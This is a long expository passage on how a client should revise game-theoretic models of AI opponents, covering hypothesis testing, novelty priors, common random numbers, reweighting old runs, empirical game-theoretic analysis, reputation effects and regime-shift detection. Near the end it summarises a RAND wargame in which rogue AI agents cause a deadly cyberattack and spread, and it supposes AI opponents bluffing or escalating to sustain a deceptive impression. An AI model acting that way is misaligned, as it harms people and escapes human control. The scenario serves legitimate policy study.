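Another way to respond to a surprise is to stop using the old model. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an investor who bases her expectations on an economic model and normally updates them by Bayes' rule. After a financial crisis to which the model had assigned a tiny probability, she begins to doubt the model.

Ortoleva's hypothesis testing model turns this into a procedure. The agent has several candidate priors in mind and a "prior over priors", which gives the probability that each candidate is the right one. It also has a threshold. It then goes through these steps:

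1. It picks the most probable candidate and uses that one alone.
2. When news arrives, it checks how probable the chosen candidate had made that news. If the probability is above the threshold, the agent applies Bayes' rule and carries on.
3. If the probability is at or below the threshold, the agent goes back to its prior over priors and updates that by Bayes' rule.
4. It picks the candidate that is now the most probable, updates it on the news, and uses it until the next surprise.

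Suppose the client had followed this procedure with a threshold of 1%, giving 95% to its two-type model and 5% to a rival model in which the opponent is deadline-sensitive. Under the two-type model, the probability of eight or more escalations in ten rounds was about 0.25%, so the client would have rejected that model. Under the rival, the probability of the same result was 68%. Updating would have raised the rival's probability to about 94%, and the client would have switched to it. The client would have switched even if it had started with only 0.4% on the rival.

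A standard Bayesian would go on using both models, weighted 94 to 6, whereas Ortoleva's agent uses only the more probable one. He defends this as realistic, because working with every conceivable model takes a lot of effort and people tend to ignore improbable ones. The procedure also covers events that had zero probability under the current model, which Bayes' rule does not. But the agent can only switch to a model that was already on its list, so the procedure would help only a client that had already thought of deadlines and set the idea aside.

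The client should also test a class of results, such as "eight or more escalations in ten rounds", rather than an exact record, and choose the class before it sees the record. Any exact sequence of events is improbable if it is long enough. Under the client's old model, the most likely record is an unbroken run of quiet rounds, and after 42 rounds even that has a probability below 1%. A client that compared exact records with a 1% threshold would by then have rejected its model whatever the opponent did.

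Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, makes this objection to Ortoleva's theory and adds that the prior over priors is flexible enough to justify almost any change of belief after the event. He still thinks that people need some freedom to abandon a model. Under Bayes' rule, someone certain that a coin is fair must call the next flip 50–50 even after 100 heads in a row. Allowing for biased coins solves that case. But a coin that alternates perfectly between heads and tails would then convince the observer that it was fair and random, and nobody can list every such pattern in advance.

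The usual argument against breaking Bayes' rule is that it exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A trader who knew that the client would change its mind after a particular record could offer one bet before the change and a partly opposite bet after it, at different odds, and profit whatever happened. Weinstein proves that a person's guaranteed loss can't exceed their initial probability of changing their mind times the most they could lose on bets made afterwards. With a 5% chance of a change and a $100 limit on later losses, a trader could be sure of winning at most $5.

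The result should reassure a client that worries about being inconsistent, but it covers only guaranteed losses. A client that switches to a wrong model can lose much more than $5 by acting on it.

### How probable the new type becomes

The client can now add the deadline-sensitive type and weigh the evidence for it. An opponent of this type is about 28 times as likely as an opportunist to produce the record of the ten deadline rounds, and 7.6 times as likely to produce five calm rounds without escalation. Together, these likelihood ratios multiply the odds of the new type against the opportunist by 216. The restrained type hardly matters here because it almost never escalates eight times in ten rounds.

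| Prior for the deadline-sensitive type | After the ten deadline rounds | After the five calm rounds as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 98% |
| 1% | 59% | 92% |

The two priors differ by a factor of five but lead to similar answers, so a client that cannot decide on δ loses little by trying several values. Both answers are too high, however, because the client invented the type to fit the ten rounds, setting its escalation rate at 80% to match the opponent's eight escalations.

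Part of this error is easy to correct. The client can average over every possible rate under a deadline, treating all values from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, instead of fixing the rate at 80%. The posterior then falls from 98% to 94% with the 5% prior, and from 92% to 77% with the 1% prior.

Correcting for the client's choice of deadlines as the explanation is harder. A type that escalates in exactly the eight rounds in which this opponent escalated would predict all ten rounds perfectly, so its likelihood would be 149 times that of the deadline-sensitive type. It still isn't credible, because it is one of 1,024 patterns the client could have written down, and before the first round it deserved no more belief than any of the others. The deadline-sensitive type has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the client might equally have noticed the day of the week, the sum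 in dispute or the person who signed the notice. The client can't reliably count the explanations it would have accepted.

The five calm rounds are a fairer test, because the client wrote down what each explanation predicted before it ran them. But a restrained opponent also escalates only 10% of the time without a deadline, so that type predicts the calm rounds as well as the new type does. A client that gave the new type 5% at the start and counted only the calm rounds would end at 6%. Nearly all of the new type's support comes from the rounds that suggested it. The old types have still failed the test of absolute fit, but the 98% measures only relative fit and is little evidence that the new description is right.

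Only new rounds with a deadline can test that. In Weinstein's method for planning such a test, someone who begins to suspect a new pattern names the hypothesis and specifies which future results would make them adopt it. Those results must be improbable under the old model at the time of planning, and their probabilities under that model, added up across every plan the person makes, must not exceed a fixed limit, such as 5%.

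The client might decide to adopt the new type if the opponent escalates in at least five of the next six deadline rounds. An opportunist would do so 4.1% of the time and a deadline-sensitive opponent 66% of the time, so the test is strict enough but would miss a correct type about a third of the time. Requiring at least ten escalations in fifteen rounds works better, because an opportunist would pass 3.4% of the time and a deadline-sensitive opponent 94% of the time. Either test uses up most of the client's 5% limit on the chance of dropping a sound model because of a coincidence. If the client then tests another explanation with a 4% chance of a false pass, its total chance of making that mistake could exceed the limit.

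### When a move is missing from the game

If the opponent makes a move that the model doesn't list, the client has to change the game as well as the types. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) studies how players come to know the game they are in. He distinguishes learning, which discards possibilities, from discovery, which adds them.

His simplest example is a manager who can delegate a task or do it herself. The agent has three possible actions, but she knows of only two, and delegating is better for her whichever of those he takes. She delegates, and the agent takes the third action, which is worth 10 to him and leaves her with nothing. Both players chose rationally given what they knew, but their choices can't be a lasting equilibrium because the manager now knows about the third action. The next time, she faces a different game and does the work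 herself. Neither player then learns anything new, so the game stays the same.

Schipper calls this sequence a discovery process. After each round of play, the analyst redraws the game to include what the players have discovered, then works out what rational players would do in the new version. This repeats until play brings no more discoveries. Schipper proves that every finite game of this kind has some process of rational play that reaches this point.

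The client can do the same with the formal protest that stops the clock. In its first version of the game, the opponent can only stay quiet or escalate. The client stands firm, the opponent protests, and the client adds protesting to the opponent's possible moves. It now has to estimate a payoff for a move it has seen once or twice. Schipper's examples avoid this difficulty by giving the payoffs. If a protest gives the client a payoff of 0.3, and the opponent prefers protesting to both its other moves, standing firm is worth less than the 0.4 from settling, so the client settles from then on.

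The client's list may still be incomplete even though the process has stopped. A client that always settles may never see a fourth move, even one that would greatly change its calculation. Schipper's players can also reach a resting point while still holding different views of the game. He assumes that they care only about the current round, so none of them accepts a worse result to see what happens. A client that expects many more rounds has a reason to stand firm occasionally to find out what else the opponent can do.

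Players can also disagree about a game in which every move is known. A hypergame represents this by giving each player its own picture of the game, with its own list of moves and ranking of the outcomes. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, sets out three levels. At level 0, every player sees the true game. At level 1, the players have different pictures, but each assumes the others share its own. At level 2, each player also has beliefs about the others' pictures.

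Suppose the opponent thinks that silence at a deadline means losing the dispute, while the client thinks silence has no consequences. At level 1, the client sees each escalation as aggression because it can think of no other reason to escalate. At level 2, the client allows for the opponent's mistake, so it predicts the escalations and may be able to prevent them by explaining the rules.

Trencsenyi has written a program that works backwards from a surprising result. It generates possible versions of the game as each player might see it and keeps those in which the observed moves make sense. Under the weaker of his two definitions, a move makes sense if it belongs to some equilibrium of the game as that player sees it. He applies the method to the prisoner's dilemma, where it can explain mutual cooperation by supposing that the players care about each other's results.

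Such a search can suggest explanations the client has missed, but it will usually find too many. If two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties, there are 576 possible pairs of rankings. Any given move is part of an equilibrium without randomisation in exactly half of them. The client still has to assign probabilities to the remaining explanations and find a run in which they predict different behaviour.

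### Reserving probability for the next surprise

The client's original model left no room for a new type, a new move or a new picture. The client could avoid repeating that mistake by setting aside some probability for things it has not yet imagined. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to make discoveries that they can't yet describe. To choose that probability, the client can borrow a rule from population genetics, where researchers faced the similar problem of estimating how likely the next specimen is to be of an unknown kind.

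Ewens's rule gives the probability that the next case will be new in kind as θ/(n + θ), where n is the number of cases seen so far and θ expresses how much novelty the observer expects. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) explains the rule with an imaginary urn. A black ball with weight θ stands for novelty, and each coloured ball stands for a case already seen. The observer adds a ball of a new colour after drawing the black ball, or another ball of the same colour after drawing a coloured one. As the coloured balls accumulate, drawing the black ball becomes less likely but never impossible.

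Setting θ = 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Under this rule, a client that has dealt with nine AI systems should give a 10% probability to the tenth being of a new type. If six of the nine were restrained, two were opportunists and one was deadline-sensitive, the tenth has a 60% probability of being restrained, 20% of being an opportunist and 10% of being deadline-sensitive. The rule is consistent with reverse Bayesianism because restrained systems remain three times as probable as opportunists even if the tenth system turns out to be new.

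Ewens's rule also suggests an upper limit for the prior that Karni and Vierø left open. With θ = 1, the probability that the next system is of a new kind is 5% after 19 systems and 1% after 99. The deadline-sensitive type is only one of the new kinds that might have appeared, so a client who had seen that many systems should have given it a lower probability than the total for all new kinds.

However, the result depends on θ, which the client has to choose. With θ = 2, the probability of a new kind after nine systems is 18% instead of 10%. The rule also gives the same probability whether the nine systems were all alike or all different. Schipper discusses a version with another parameter, α, between 0 and 1, in which the probability rises with the number of kinds already seen. If the client has seen k kinds, the probability of a new one is (αk + θ)/(n + θ). With three kinds among the nine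 systems, θ = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 25%.

Both versions assume that the order of the cases doesn't matter. That is doubtful for AI systems, because developers keep releasing new ones, and a long run of familiar behaviour from last year's models may be weak evidence about this year's. The client should also count systems that share one underlying model as closer to one case than to several. Correcting for either problem would raise the reserve.

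The reserve has no escalation rate, since nobody knows what an unimagined system would do. The client can still find the range of its effect by assuming first that such a system never escalates, then that it always does. For the tenth system, in a round without a deadline, the three known types contribute 15 percentage points to the chance of escalation, and the 10% reserve adds between 0 and 10 points. The total is at most 25%, which is below the 30% at which the client should settle, so the client can stand firm whatever the new kind is like. In a round with a deadline, the known types contribute 22 points, so the total is between 22% and 32%. Standing firm is then the wrong choice only if a new kind of system would escalate more than 80% of the time.

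## Rerunning the model and comparing the results

The client has added a type to its model and assigned that type a probability. It now has to rerun the model (solve or simulate it again) to find out which forecasts and decisions this changes. As in its earlier tests, it should start by changing one thing at a time. It also needs to keep random differences between runs out of the comparison.

### One change at a time

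A controlled comparison has six steps:

1. Freeze the old version. The client saves the code, payoffs, probabilities, instructions and random seeds, and notes the exact version of any AI model that plays in the simulation. It checks that the saved copy reproduces the old results. It also keeps the full record of the old runs, because a developer may withdraw an AI model.
2. Write down the conclusions to compare, such as the forecast chance of escalation and the decision to settle or stand firm, before running anything new.
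3. Change one assumption and leave everything else alone.
4. Run both versions with the same random draws, so that most chance differences cancel.
5. Do the same for each of the other assumptions, then change them together.
6. Report which conclusions flipped, meaning that the decision or the equilibrium changed and not just a number, and which change was responsible.

Suppose the client expects a new opponent and wants to know what to do in a round with a deadline. It adds the deadline-sensitive type at 10%, which under reverse Bayesianism leaves 72% for restrained opponents and 18% for opportunists. It also lowers the payoff for an escalation from −1 to −2, because it has learned that an escalation does twice the damage it had assumed.

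| Version | Chance of escalation | Value of standing firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 16% | 0.68 | Stand firm |
| New type only | 22.4% | 0.55 | Stand firm |
| Higher damage only | 16% | 0.52 | Stand firm |
| Both changes | 22.4% | 0.33 | Settle |

Neither change alters the decision by itself, but together they do. The combined loss is 0.35, more than the sum of the separate losses (0.13 + 0.16 = 0.29), because the new type brings extra escalations and each escalation now causes a larger loss. In a round without a deadline, standing firm is still worth 0.54 with both changes. The client would therefore report that its decision changed only for rounds with a deadline.

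Five changes can be combined in 32 ways. A client that can't run them all can learn most of what it needs from 12 runs: the old version, each change alone, all five together, and each set of four. The sets of four show which changes the final result depends on.

### Sharing the random draws

The client can solve this small game by hand. Larger strategic models are usually simulations in which random numbers determine which type appears and what it does, so two runs can differ even if no assumption has changed. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) describes the usual remedy of comparing alternatives under the same random conditions. A computer produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

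If Y₀ is a result from the old version and Y₁ the matching result from the new one, the variance of the difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. It is zero for independent runs, and shared draws usually make it positive. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 each round, and the opponent escalates if the number is below its escalation rate. With rates of 16% in the old version and 30% in the new one, a shared draw gives different results only when it lies between 0.16 and 0.30. The variance of the difference is then 0.12, compared with 0.34 for independent draws.

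Reusing the seed often isn't enough. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small model of an infection. The program draws one random number to determine whether the first person falls ill and, if so, another for the incubation period. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program skips the second draw. The next person then receives the second number in the sequence instead of the third, which can change whether they fall ill for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. The client's program would have the same problem if it drew an extra number for the damage after every escalation, because one additional escalation would change the random numbers used in every later round.

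Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "dispute 12, round 3, escalation". The event then gets the same number in both versions, whatever happened before it. An event that exists in only one version, such as a protest that the old model did not allow, has no match in the other.

Someone has to decide which events in the two versions count as the same and so get the same random draw. If the new version replaces the opponent in round 3, the client can tie the draw to the round, so that both opponents get the same one, or to the pair of players, so that they don't. The first choice assumes the model already includes every relevant difference between the opponents. A draw's label is too general if it leaves out the round, because the program then uses one draw for the whole dispute, and an opponent with a fixed escalation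 rate either escalates every time or never does.

The client can check that the draws are aligned by using a placebo, a change that should have no effect. For example, it could add a "new" type that behaves exactly like the restrained one and takes its probability from the restrained type alone. If any result changes, the draws are not aligned. Identical results are reassuring but don't prove that the draws will stay aligned after a real change.

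In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) measured how many fewer runs are needed when random draws are fully aligned than when runs merely start from the same seed. In a simulation of 100,000 people, they added treatment to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. When 10% of mothers received it, aligned draws cut the number of runs needed for a given precision 38-fold. When 90% received it, the reduction was threefold. In a simulation of HIV prevention, the reduction fell from 24-fold after five years to 1.4-fold after fifty, as the effects spread to most of the population. The client can therefore expect the largest reductions when it makes a small change and looks at the first few rounds.

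When Klein and colleagues compared runs without matching the random draws, some comparisons suggested that an HIV prevention programme had caused more infections. Nearly all of these results disappeared once the draws matched. A client that compared single pairs of runs could likewise conclude that a more aggressive opponent had made the dispute calmer.

A language model also uses random numbers to choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a set of probabilities. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave several models the same random numbers as the models answered test questions. The researchers reached the same conclusions about average performance with up to 75% fewer samples. The method assumes that the models share a vocabulary, and the researchers expect it to help most when the models are similar,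 such as two versions of one original.

The client might try sharing random numbers between runs of one AI model under two sets of instructions, though Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same prompt. Once two replies diverge, their tokens no longer correspond to the same decisions, so the benefit may be small over a long game. The client also needs to control how the model draws its random numbers, which may not be possible if another company runs the model. The client should compare average results rather than count how many pairs each version "won", because sharing random numbers leaves the averages unchanged but can alter the win rates.

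### How many runs a comparison needs

The client's old forecast was 16%, and it should settle when the chance of escalation passes 30%. A simulation that is meant to guide this decision must at least be able to tell those two rates apart. For independent runs that each end with or without an escalation, the number needed in each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

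The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, the accepted risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 16% and 30%, n is about 140 runs per version. Perfectly aligned draws would reduce this to about 50 pairs.

Detecting a smaller change takes many more runs. The rise from 16% to 22.4% in the client's table would take about 590 independent runs per version. A tournament the size of Payne's (21 games), run once for each version, would reliably detect a rise from 16% only if the new rate were about 56% or higher. A few runs of each of League and Dawson's three versions could reveal only a very large effect.

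The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Ten rounds against one opponent usually give less information than ten separate runs, because the opponent's type affects every round and earlier moves affect later ones. Even a very large number of runs removes only the uncertainty due to chance, so a precise forecast can still come from a model with a wrong payoff or a missing move.

### When old runs can be reused

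If a change affects only the probabilities, the client may be able to reweight its old runs instead of repeating them. Each old run x receives an importance weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

This is the run's likelihood ratio in favour of the new assumptions. The client multiplies each result by its weight and takes the average.

Suppose the client has 1,000 old runs, 800 with restrained opponents and 200 with opportunists, and wants a forecast that treats the two types as equally likely. Each restrained run gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each opportunist run gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted escalation rate is 25%, the same as if the client had simulated the new mixture, but the estimate is less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 640, so the 1,000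 reweighted runs are about as informative as 640 new ones.

In *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method*, Feng and Song (2020) use such weights to share runs among many scenarios, and report that this reduces simulation effort by orders of magnitude. Their method requires every scenario to allow the same set of inputs, so that the weights never involve division by zero. Each run must also use a fixed number of random inputs, and the rule that turns inputs into results must stay the same. A protest that stops the clock could break all three conditions.

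A new type breaks the first one. No old run contains a deadline-sensitive opponent, so P_old is zero for any run that does, and that run's weight is undefined. The calculation may not produce an error, because the client calculates weights only for the runs it has. With the new type at 10%, every restrained run gets a weight of 0.72/0.8 and every opportunist run gets 0.18/0.2, both equal to 0.9. Many programs, including Feng and Song's, divide the weights by their average. All the weights then become 1, and the forecast is 16% again, as it was before the client added the new type. The client can catch this by checking the average before the division. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the probability of the opponents that the old runs left out.

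The client can partly get around this if the new type uses only familiar moves. Opportunists both escalate and stay quiet, so the client could treat their old runs as runs of a deadline-sensitive opponent and reweight them. To raise the escalation rate from 40% to 80%, the client would multiply a run's weight by 2 for each escalation and divide it by 3 for each quiet round. After ten rounds, the weights vary so much that 1,000 old runs are about as informative as six new ones. Reweighting is impossible if the new type makes a move that nobody made before, since the old runs contain no information about what follows that move.

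A better approach is to simulate only the missing type of opponent, the deadline-sensitive one. The old runs gave a 16% chance of escalation and still apply to the other 90% of opponents. If new runs give 80% for the deadline-sensitive type, the combined forecast is 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 80%, or 22.4%. This is correct as long as no other player changes its strategy in response to the new type.

### Letting the other players adapt

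The client can add an agent to a strategic model in two ways. The first, used in the calculation above, is to insert it while keeping everyone else's strategy fixed. This forecasts the first encounters, before the others have had time to respond. The second is to solve the game again, so that each player chooses its best strategy knowing that the new type exists. This forecasts where play may end up once the others adapt, and the two forecasts can differ greatly.

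This example has 82 opponents, 72 restrained and 10 deadline-sensitive, and leaves out opportunists. At first, only deadline-sensitive opponents set deadlines. If the client always stands firm, it averages 0.8 against restrained opponents and −0.6 against deadline-sensitive ones, or 0.63 overall. The new policy of settling whenever there is a deadline raises the overall average to 0.75, provided the opponents' strategies stay fixed.

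But a restrained opponent can exploit that policy by bluffing with a deadline. The client then accepts 0.4 when it could have had 1, and the opponent gains up to 0.6. The client can't tell a bluff from a real threat, so its best choice depends on q, the share of deadlines that come from restrained opponents. Standing firm is worth 0.8q − 0.6(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.4 from settling when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The client should stop settling above that point.

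The table includes this extra strategy. It assumes that a successful bluff earns the full 0.6 and that a failed one lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.2. The first figure is the client's average payoff, and the second is how much a restrained opponent gains compared with setting no deadline.

| | No bluffing | Restrained opponents bluff |
|---|---|---|
| **Client stands firm under deadlines** | 0.63 / 0 | 0.63 / −0.2 |
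| **Client settles under deadlines** | 0.75 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.6 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If nobody bluffs, the client does better to settle. But if the client settles, restrained opponents do better to bluff. The client then does better to stand firm, and once it does, they do better not to bluff. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. Restrained opponents bluff about 35% of the time, so exactly 5/7 of all deadlines are bluffs, and the client settles in response to a quarter of deadlines.

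The client's average in this equilibrium is 0.63, the same as if it had always stood firm. The new policy appeared to gain 0.12 per dispute only because the first calculation left out any response to it. If a failed bluff carried no penalty, restrained opponents could set a deadline every time. Bluffs would then make up 88% of deadlines, and the client would stand firm and again average 0.63.

In a larger game, the client may not think of the bluff or be able to calculate the payoffs by hand. Empirical game-theoretic analysis deals with such games by combining simulation and equilibrium calculations. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald describe it in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of more than twenty years of work. The basic procedure is a loop:

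1. The analyst chooses a few strategies for each player, usually starting with the most obvious ones.
2. They simulate the combinations of these strategies many times and put the average payoffs in a table.
3. They solve the table for an equilibrium.
4. They look for a profitable deviation, a strategy that would earn one player more while the others kept to the equilibrium.
5. If they find one outside the table, they add it, simulate the match-ups that involve it, fill in the new entries and solve again.

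The loop ends when no deviation the analyst tries gains a player more than a small amount. Regret is the most any player could gain by changing only its own strategy, and it is zero in an exact equilibrium. In the client's game, settling under deadlines has zero regret until the client adds bluffing to the table, which raises the regret to 0.6.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in three auctions, held one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the item is worth to them: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for all three to bid 0.3, which earns each of them 51.5. The researchers then add a fourth strategy, 0.4. Averaging the results for 0.3 and 0.5 suggests that a bidder who switches to 0.4 would earn 47.85. The simulated figure is 50.48, which is higher than that estimate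 but still less than 51.5, so it remains an equilibrium for all three to bid 0.3.

Checking an equilibrium takes much less work than completing the table. Because the bidders are interchangeable, three strategies give 10 distinct combinations and four give 20. Only one of the ten new combinations, a single bidder at 0.4 against two at 0.3, is needed to check whether all three should keep bidding 0.3. Completing the table quickly becomes impractical, since ten interchangeable players with ten strategies have 92,378 combinations.

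An equilibrium of the table may still fail in the real game, because the loop tests only the strategies it includes. Nachbar (1989) found this problem in a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which cooperation thrived. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* shows that Axelrod's restricted set of strategies had created equilibria with full cooperation and removed the one with full defection. When Nachbar ran simulations that kept the original game's equilibrium, cooperation could last for long periods but eventually died out. An analyst who reports that AI systems settle into peace should therefore list the strategies tested, including the ones meant to break that peace.

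### How an unlikely type can change everyone's play

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows why ignoring a type with a probability of a few per cent can be a serious mistake. Two players, Row and Column, repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a* (more than 1), and the cooperator gets *b* (less than 0). If the players know that both are rational and know when the game ends, they defect in every round, for the same reason that Chupilkin's agents gave for attacking early.

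Kreps and colleagues then suppose that Column thinks there is a small probability, δ, that Row can play only tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

If an analyst added this type but kept Column's strategy fixed, the results would barely change. Column would still defect every time, so a tit-for-tat Row would cooperate on the first move and then defect for the rest of the game. With δ at 10%, one move would change in one game out of ten.

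Solving the game again gives a very different result, because a rational Row now has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If it defects after Column has cooperated, it reveals that it is rational, and both players defect from then on. That earns Row at most a. Kreps and colleagues prove that with n rounds left, continuing to imitate earns at least q(n − 2) + 4b − a, where q is the probability that Column currently gives to tit for tat. Imitation is therefore better whenever

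n > (2a − 4b + 2q) / q.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 10%, the right-hand side is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a rational Row plays tit for tat for at least the first 928. Both kinds of Row behave alike in those rounds, so Column learns nothing and q stays at 10%. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. If the players are in an equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for one of them without being worse for the other, neither defects while more than 73 rounds remain.

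These limits are cautious. If Column were certain that Row played tit for tat, the formula would still allow defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one. The result is mainly about long games, and in a ten-round dispute with the same payoffs and q = 10%, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation.

The forecast depends on what type an analyst adds, as well as on the type's probability. Suppose that Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that Column does not. Column will defect in the last round, and so will Row, because it enjoys cooperating only if Column cooperates too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so both sides defect throughout the game. If each side thinks that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation can last until near the end, but there are also equilibria where it doesn't. A client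 that describes a new type by its payoffs may therefore get a different forecast from one that describes it by a rule of behaviour, even if both descriptions fit the same record.

Cooperation can survive even when Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, provided that Row isn't sure that Column knows. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reports that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible. When the client solves its game again, it should state what the players believe about each other as well as what is true.

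Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. An AI system may not protect its reputation in the same way, so the client should test for imitation before relying on it. Imitation could make the client's dispute worse, because a restrained opponent that benefits from seeming deadline-sensitive might escalate occasionally to keep up the impression. The single-round table leaves out this possibility.

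### A scenario that people played four times

Researchers can also rerun a strategic scenario with human players, but with much less control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants played senior American officials who had to advise the president after a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first of two turns, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

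The participants recommended different kinds of response depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to stop the agent from spreading. They thought the United States could not do both.

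The four runs are not a controlled comparison. They involved 14, 13, 12 and 11 people. Analysts made up most of the first three groups, while the fourth consisted entirely of current or former government officials. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If one group had acted differently from another, nobody could have told whether the players or the scenario changes were responsible. Comparing the two turns has the same problem, because the players learned who the attacker was just as the crisis worsened.

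Smith and colleagues don't claim to have measured such effects, and they plan to look for trends only when they have enough runs. They also propose to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly. This would be a useful test if they kept the rest of the script the same and randomly assigned people to the two versions. They would need new participants for each run, because previous ones would already know about the AI agents. With four runs of each version, the difference in a yes-or-no outcome would be significant at the 5% level only if the outcome occurred in all four runs of one version and none of the other.

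Human exercises are better for finding missing strategies. Participants in Robot Insurgency asked for a private channel to China about rogue AI, a way to shut down selected machines, and communications that the AI agents could not compromise. An analyst could add each of these moves to a simulation and use the loop of empirical game-theoretic analysis to see how the other players would respond.

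## How quickly to revise the model

The client has to decide how far a single observation should change its forecast and how often to reconsider the strategic model itself. If it rebuilds the model after every escalation, it will often be reacting to chance, but if it waits until it is certain, it may spend months making forecasts from a wrong model of its opponent.

### How far one escalation should move the forecast

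A regime shift is a change in the process that produces the behaviour, rather than chance variation within it. Suppose the client's opponent has long been restrained, escalating in 10% of rounds, but its owner could switch at any time to an opportunistic system that escalates in 40%. The opponent now escalates in a round without a deadline. The likelihood ratio in favour of a switch is 4, but the client's conclusion should also depend on how often owners switch.

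If the chance of a switch before any given round is 2%, the odds of a switch rise from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 8%. If the chance is 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to even, a probability of 50%.

The client repeats the calculation each round. If p is the current probability that the opponent has switched and q is the chance of a switch per round, the client first replaces p with p + (1 − p)q. After the round, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio.

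| Escalations in a row | Probability of a switch if q = 2% | Probability of a switch if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 86% |
| 3 | 64% | 97% |
| 4 | 88% | 99% |

The client should settle once its forecast for the next round passes 30%. That takes two escalations in a row if q is 20%, but four if q is 2%.

The effect of quiet rounds also depends on q. When q is 2%, the probability of a switch stays near 4% through a long run of quiet rounds. When q is 20%, it climbs towards 50% even if the opponent never escalates, because a switch has almost certainly had time to happen and opportunists are quiet 60% of the time.

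The client can estimate q from how often the owner changes the AI system. If there is one round a week and the owner installs a new version about every ten weeks, a new version arrives in about 10% of rounds. Some new versions behave like the old ones, so q is at most about 10%. After one escalation, the probability of a switch would then be at most 31%.

### Why intuition gets this wrong

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people judge such changes. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, it could switch permanently to a second, mostly blue urn. Participants knew what was in both urns and how likely a switch was. Depending on the setting, drawing a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely from the second urn as from the first, and the chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%.

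In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. They paid too much attention to the colours they saw and too little to the system that produced them, a bias Massey and Wu call system neglect. In the model the researchers fitted to the estimates, participants treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2.1, and a ratio of 9 as if it were about 5.6.

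Massey and Wu's hypothesis is only about how people's reactions differ between settings, although the result is often summarised as saying that we overreact to noisy signals in stable settings and underreact to precise signals in unstable ones. In 11 of the 12 settings in this experiment, participants moved their estimates less than Bayes' rule required, and the shortfall was largest where signals were precise and switches common.

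A second experiment tested whether random error could explain the pattern. Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls that implied nearly the same chance of a switch in different settings. For instance, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance in one noisy, stable setting, and the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost the same chance in a precise, unstable one. Participants still gave higher estimates in the noisy, stable settings, and 29 of the 32 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

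In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of each ball before they saw it. Under Bayes' rule, they should have predicted blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they first predicted blue when the correct probability of a switch averaged 11%. That is about the probability after two blue balls at the start, but Bayes' rule would have required seven in a row. In the most precise and least stable setting, they first predicted blue when the probability averaged 90%, although a single blue ball at the start makes a switch 69% likely.

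These two figures probably exaggerate the bias. In the noisy setting, the correct probability rarely reaches 50% within ten balls, so almost any careless guess of blue counts as an overreaction. In the precise setting, each ball moves the probability so much that it would often be well above 50% by the time even a perfect forecaster first predicted blue.

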